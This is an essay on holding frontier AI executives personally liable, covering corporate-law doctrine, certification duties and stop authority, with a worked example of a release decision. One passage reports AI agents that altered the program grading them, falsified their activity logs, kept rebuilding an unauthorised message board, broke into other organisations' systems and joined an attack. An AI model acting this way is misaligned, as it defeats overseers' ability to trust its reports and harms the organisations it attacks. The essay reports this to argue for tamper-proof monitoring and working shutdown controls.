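Personal punishment is most useful when a company could not pay for the harm. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) describes managers' liability as a backstop for companies with too few assets. The disasters that legislators worry about would cost more than even frontier developers could pay. If a developer worth $500 billion caused a $2 trillion pandemic, three-quarters of the damage would go unpaid, and its shareholders would lose no more if the pandemic were even worse.

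The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes making frontier developers strictly liable, so that victims would not need to prove negligence from evidence held inside the company. This would help victims when the company can afford the damages, but a bankrupt company still could not pay, and no executive could cover the missing $1.5 trillion. A personal penalty would therefore have to work by deterring the harmful decision.

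The second condition is that the company cannot discipline its own people. Polinsky and Shavell point out that dismissal hurts less when other employers are hiring. AI researchers are in great demand, so the threat of dismissal may deter them less. Employees may also expect to escape blame because they work in a team. If they expect to escape it half the time, the punishment must be twice as large to have the same effect.

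The chief executive is the hardest person to discipline. The board can dismiss them, but its members may also want a fast release. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that even top executives seldom had more than a few million dollars, whereas the founders of AI companies can own shares worth billions. These founders have more to lose, but a $1 million fine is a tiny fraction of their wealth, and their shares may gain value if they release a model before their rivals do.

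Finally, the person has to be able to prevent the harm. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examines liability for people who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as a company's accountants or lawyers. The success of this liability depends on how easily a wrongdoer can find someone more willing to cooperate. A safety executive is a gatekeeper only if a release needs her approval. If the chief executive can get approval from her deputy instead, punishing her does little good.

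The American responsible corporate officer doctrine also ties punishment to power. Burger (1975), writing for the Supreme Court in *United States v. Park*, made clear that a title alone is not enough to convict. John Park, the supermarket president, admitted that the people responsible for the rat-infested warehouse were, with one exception, the same people responsible for a warehouse the government had already warned him about.

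An AI chief executive who relied on a testing team that had already missed a dangerous ability would be in a position similar to Park's. A safety officer who could only give advice would have a good argument that they were powerless. Once a defendant offers evidence of powerlessness, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had the power to act.

The doctrine's effect on behaviour is hard to judge because prosecutors have used it so little. Skadden (2018) describes cases as rare in the three decades after *Park*, and Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017) adds that the Justice Department seldom uses it to seek prison for supervisors.

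Some reformers would rather prosecute the company. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes that a developer be guilty of a crime if an AI system it developed and deployed causes serious harm, unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not have to show what any individual intended. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also discusses treating developers as a group, since often no one person intends or foresees the harm.

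Slabe argues that convicting a company would damage its officers' careers and let a court order reforms. That may be enough at a company whose board controls its chief executive. If the board is weak, though, the threat of a conviction has the same limits as the threat of a fine, and a personal duty on the chief executive would add something.

### If the company pays the fine

According to Kraakman, companies with plenty of money invariably reimburse their managers or buy them insurance, so a fine may cost the executive nothing.

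Polinsky and Shavell would let companies reimburse or insure their employees' fines, provided that the employee's liability and the company's add up to the harm. Somebody then bears the full cost, and the company can decide whether sparing its staff the risk is worth some loss of care. But when a disaster bankrupts the company, the combined liability falls short of the harm, and personal penalties are most useful in such disasters. Legislators therefore have good reason to prohibit frontier developers from reimbursing or insuring these fines.

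Companies could respond by paying executives more, but this weakens the incentive much less than reimbursing their fines does, because an executive who has received a raise still loses money when fined. In the numerical example, the employer pays an average of $1,000 extra to compensate for the risk of the fine, and the employee still becomes careful.

### If the wrong person takes the blame

*The Crime of Doing Nothing*, a critique of the *Park* rule by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the crime as "being in the wrong position at the wrong time". Petrin's *Circumscribing the "Prosecutor's Ticket to Tag the Elite"* (2012) also criticises the rule.

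A safety officer has more reason to fear that her superiors will choose the risk and leave her to explain it. Canada's planned penalties could have this effect, because they would fall more easily on a biological safety officer than on the managers above her.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that companies record, before they act, who challenged a decision and who made it. If the chief executive overrules the safety officer, the chief executive's name goes on the record. A law could then require whoever overruled the safety officer to show that they had taken reasonable care. The record would protect the safety officer as a written warning protects a BSO.

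A company might also do without a separate AI officer. British financial regulators asked whether AI needed its own named senior manager, and most of the feedback was against the idea, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability*. That makes sense in a bank, because a head of lending who uses AI to approve loans should not be able to blame a head of AI. AI is a frontier developer's whole business, so the equivalent there would be to hold the chief executive responsible.

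### If people become afraid to look

Penalizing every problem gives both people and companies a reason not to find problems. Kraakman's survey cites the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who showed that a company may monitor its staff less if the results could help convict it. Hamdani and Klement likewise show that very harsh penalties on a professional firm can discourage it from monitoring.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) considers several remedies, including legal protection for what a company discovers by investigating itself. Canada protects laboratories' accident reports in a similar way.

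According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. An automatic fine for each break-in would have given an executive a reason not to order that search, whereas a law that punished only failing to look or hiding the results would have given her a reason to order it sooner.

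Fear can also make people too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell warn that if courts sometimes punish careful employees by mistake, others will take excessive precautions or avoid useful work. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging a decision by the evidence and warnings available when the executive made it, whatever happened afterwards. This is the right standard, but a jury might struggle to apply it after a catastrophe.

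Some good candidates will turn the job down anyway. British banks still fill thousands of senior posts, which suggests that people will accept a small personal risk, but this is weak evidence of how they would react to a serious chance of prison.

### If nobody knows what the standard is

A Responsible Official can check whether someone inspected every registered room this year, but a general duty to be careful with AI is much harder to check. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating in September 2026 whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. An executive named under such a law would want to know which steps count as reasonable.

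Companies' own promises may be part of the answer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when developers publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that reasonable care means meeting those standards. A court could then treat a voluntary framework as evidence against a company that ignored it. But this would also give company lawyers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, so legislators would need to set a minimum standard, which industry would probably resist. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies.

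A law can be precise about procedure even where experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable. It could require the named executive to read the full test results, answer each written warning before a release and state what remains unknown. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have companies decide in advance which checks they must finish before the next step, and publish how long each model took to build and to check.

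An executive could complete every required step and still release a dangerous model. But if she skipped a step, a regulator could prove the breach without establishing how dangerous the model was.

### What does not transfer from the laboratory

| Subject | Pathogen laboratory | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| What the named person guards | An inventory of listed organisms | Model weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original |
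| Where it is | Registered rooms | Several data centres, or anywhere once the weights are public |
| What people do with it | Activities listed in the registration or licence | Uses that the developer cannot fully foresee |
| How to check that it is safe | Inspections against written containment rules | Tests whose meaning experts dispute |
| Who decides on the biggest risks | Regulator approves agents and restricted experiments | Usually the chief executive |

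The table overstates the contrast. Laboratories have forgotten samples, shipped live anthrax they believed was dead and let live virus into a leaking drain. An official who finds an unlisted vial can still lock it away or destroy it, but an AI executive who learns that someone has stolen a model's weights cannot get all the copies back, so her authority would have to cover security before any theft.

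AI systems can also interfere with the tests. In the OpenAI incident, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had been using without permission, but the agents built a new one within days after testing resumed. Slabe cites an outside investigation that found around 1,200 agents on an unauthorised board and 700 that took part in the attack on another company.

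An AI executive needs evidence from monitoring systems that the model cannot change, because a model, unlike a pathogen, might be able to alter the records used to oversee it. The executive also needs working shutdown controls, because legal authority to stop a system is useless if nobody has the technical means to stop it.

A US laboratory's regulator largely decides which risks are acceptable when it approves the laboratory's agents and activities, so the Responsible Official mainly keeps the work within the approved limits. The California and New York laws do not require approval for each AI model, so an executive named under laws like these would have to judge whether a new risk was acceptable. This is the most important difference between the two roles, and it means the executive would need more power and more protection than a Responsible Official.

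### A release on ambiguous test results

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model on Friday. To test whether it could help beginners make biological weapons, the safety team gave 40 volunteers a harmless practice task. Seven of the 20 who used the model succeeded, as did four of the 20 who worked without it.

The difference is 15 percentage points, but with so few volunteers the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 12-point decrease to a 42-point increase. A researcher has also warned in writing that the volunteers had only one day, while a real attacker could take months. A trial with 400 volunteers would reduce the margin of error from about 27 points to about 9, but would take six weeks. The chief executive asks the company's named executive to approve the release.

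If the law makes the accountable executive only a contact, her approval has no legal significance. The company can release a model without it, and she need not see the test results. The regulator can contact her if someone later uses the model in an attack.

A certification duty would make the accountable executive look at the trial results, but its effect depends on the wording. She could honestly sign a statement that, to her knowledge, the model does not give beginners substantial help, because the trial did not establish that it does. After an attack, prosecutors would have to prove that she knew otherwise.

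A statement like the one in California's SB 1047 would be harder for her to sign, because she would have to describe what she had checked. She would have to tell the state's attorney general about the 40 volunteers, and leaving out the researcher's warning would look bad later. She might well decide that waiting six weeks was easier. But if she refused to sign, the chief executive could replace her with someone who would.

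An accountable executive with stop authority and protection from dismissal could refuse to proceed and keep her job. The protection would also have to cover subtler pressure, such as cutting her bonus or moving her staff to another team. The company should still be able to dismiss her for misconduct or incompetence, perhaps with the agreement of independent directors and notice to the regulator.

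Her power would need limits too, because a delay has costs. Suppose a six-week delay would cost the company and its customers $200 million, and an attack would cause $100 billion in damage. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points, and nobody could tell from 40 volunteers whether it would. An executive who can be punished for a bad release but not for a needless delay will tend to delay.

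A law could let the accountable executive block a release for six weeks if she explains in writing what evidence would change her mind. The board could overrule her, but it would have to record its reasons and the names of the directors who voted to do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest similar limits for an outside supervisor, including a short emergency stop, a fast appeal and a published record of every override.

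The stop would also have to apply inside the company. Otherwise staff could keep using the model for six weeks, during which it might attack other systems or someone might steal it. Slabe's proposed offence covers internal use for much the same reason.

Suppose the larger trial then finds a difference of 8 points, with a margin of error of about 8. The executive could be fairly confident that the model does not raise beginners' success rate by 40 points, but she would still have no agreed rule for deciding whether an 8-point increase is too large. She could approve the release with stronger filters on biological questions, or refuse again and leave the decision to the board.
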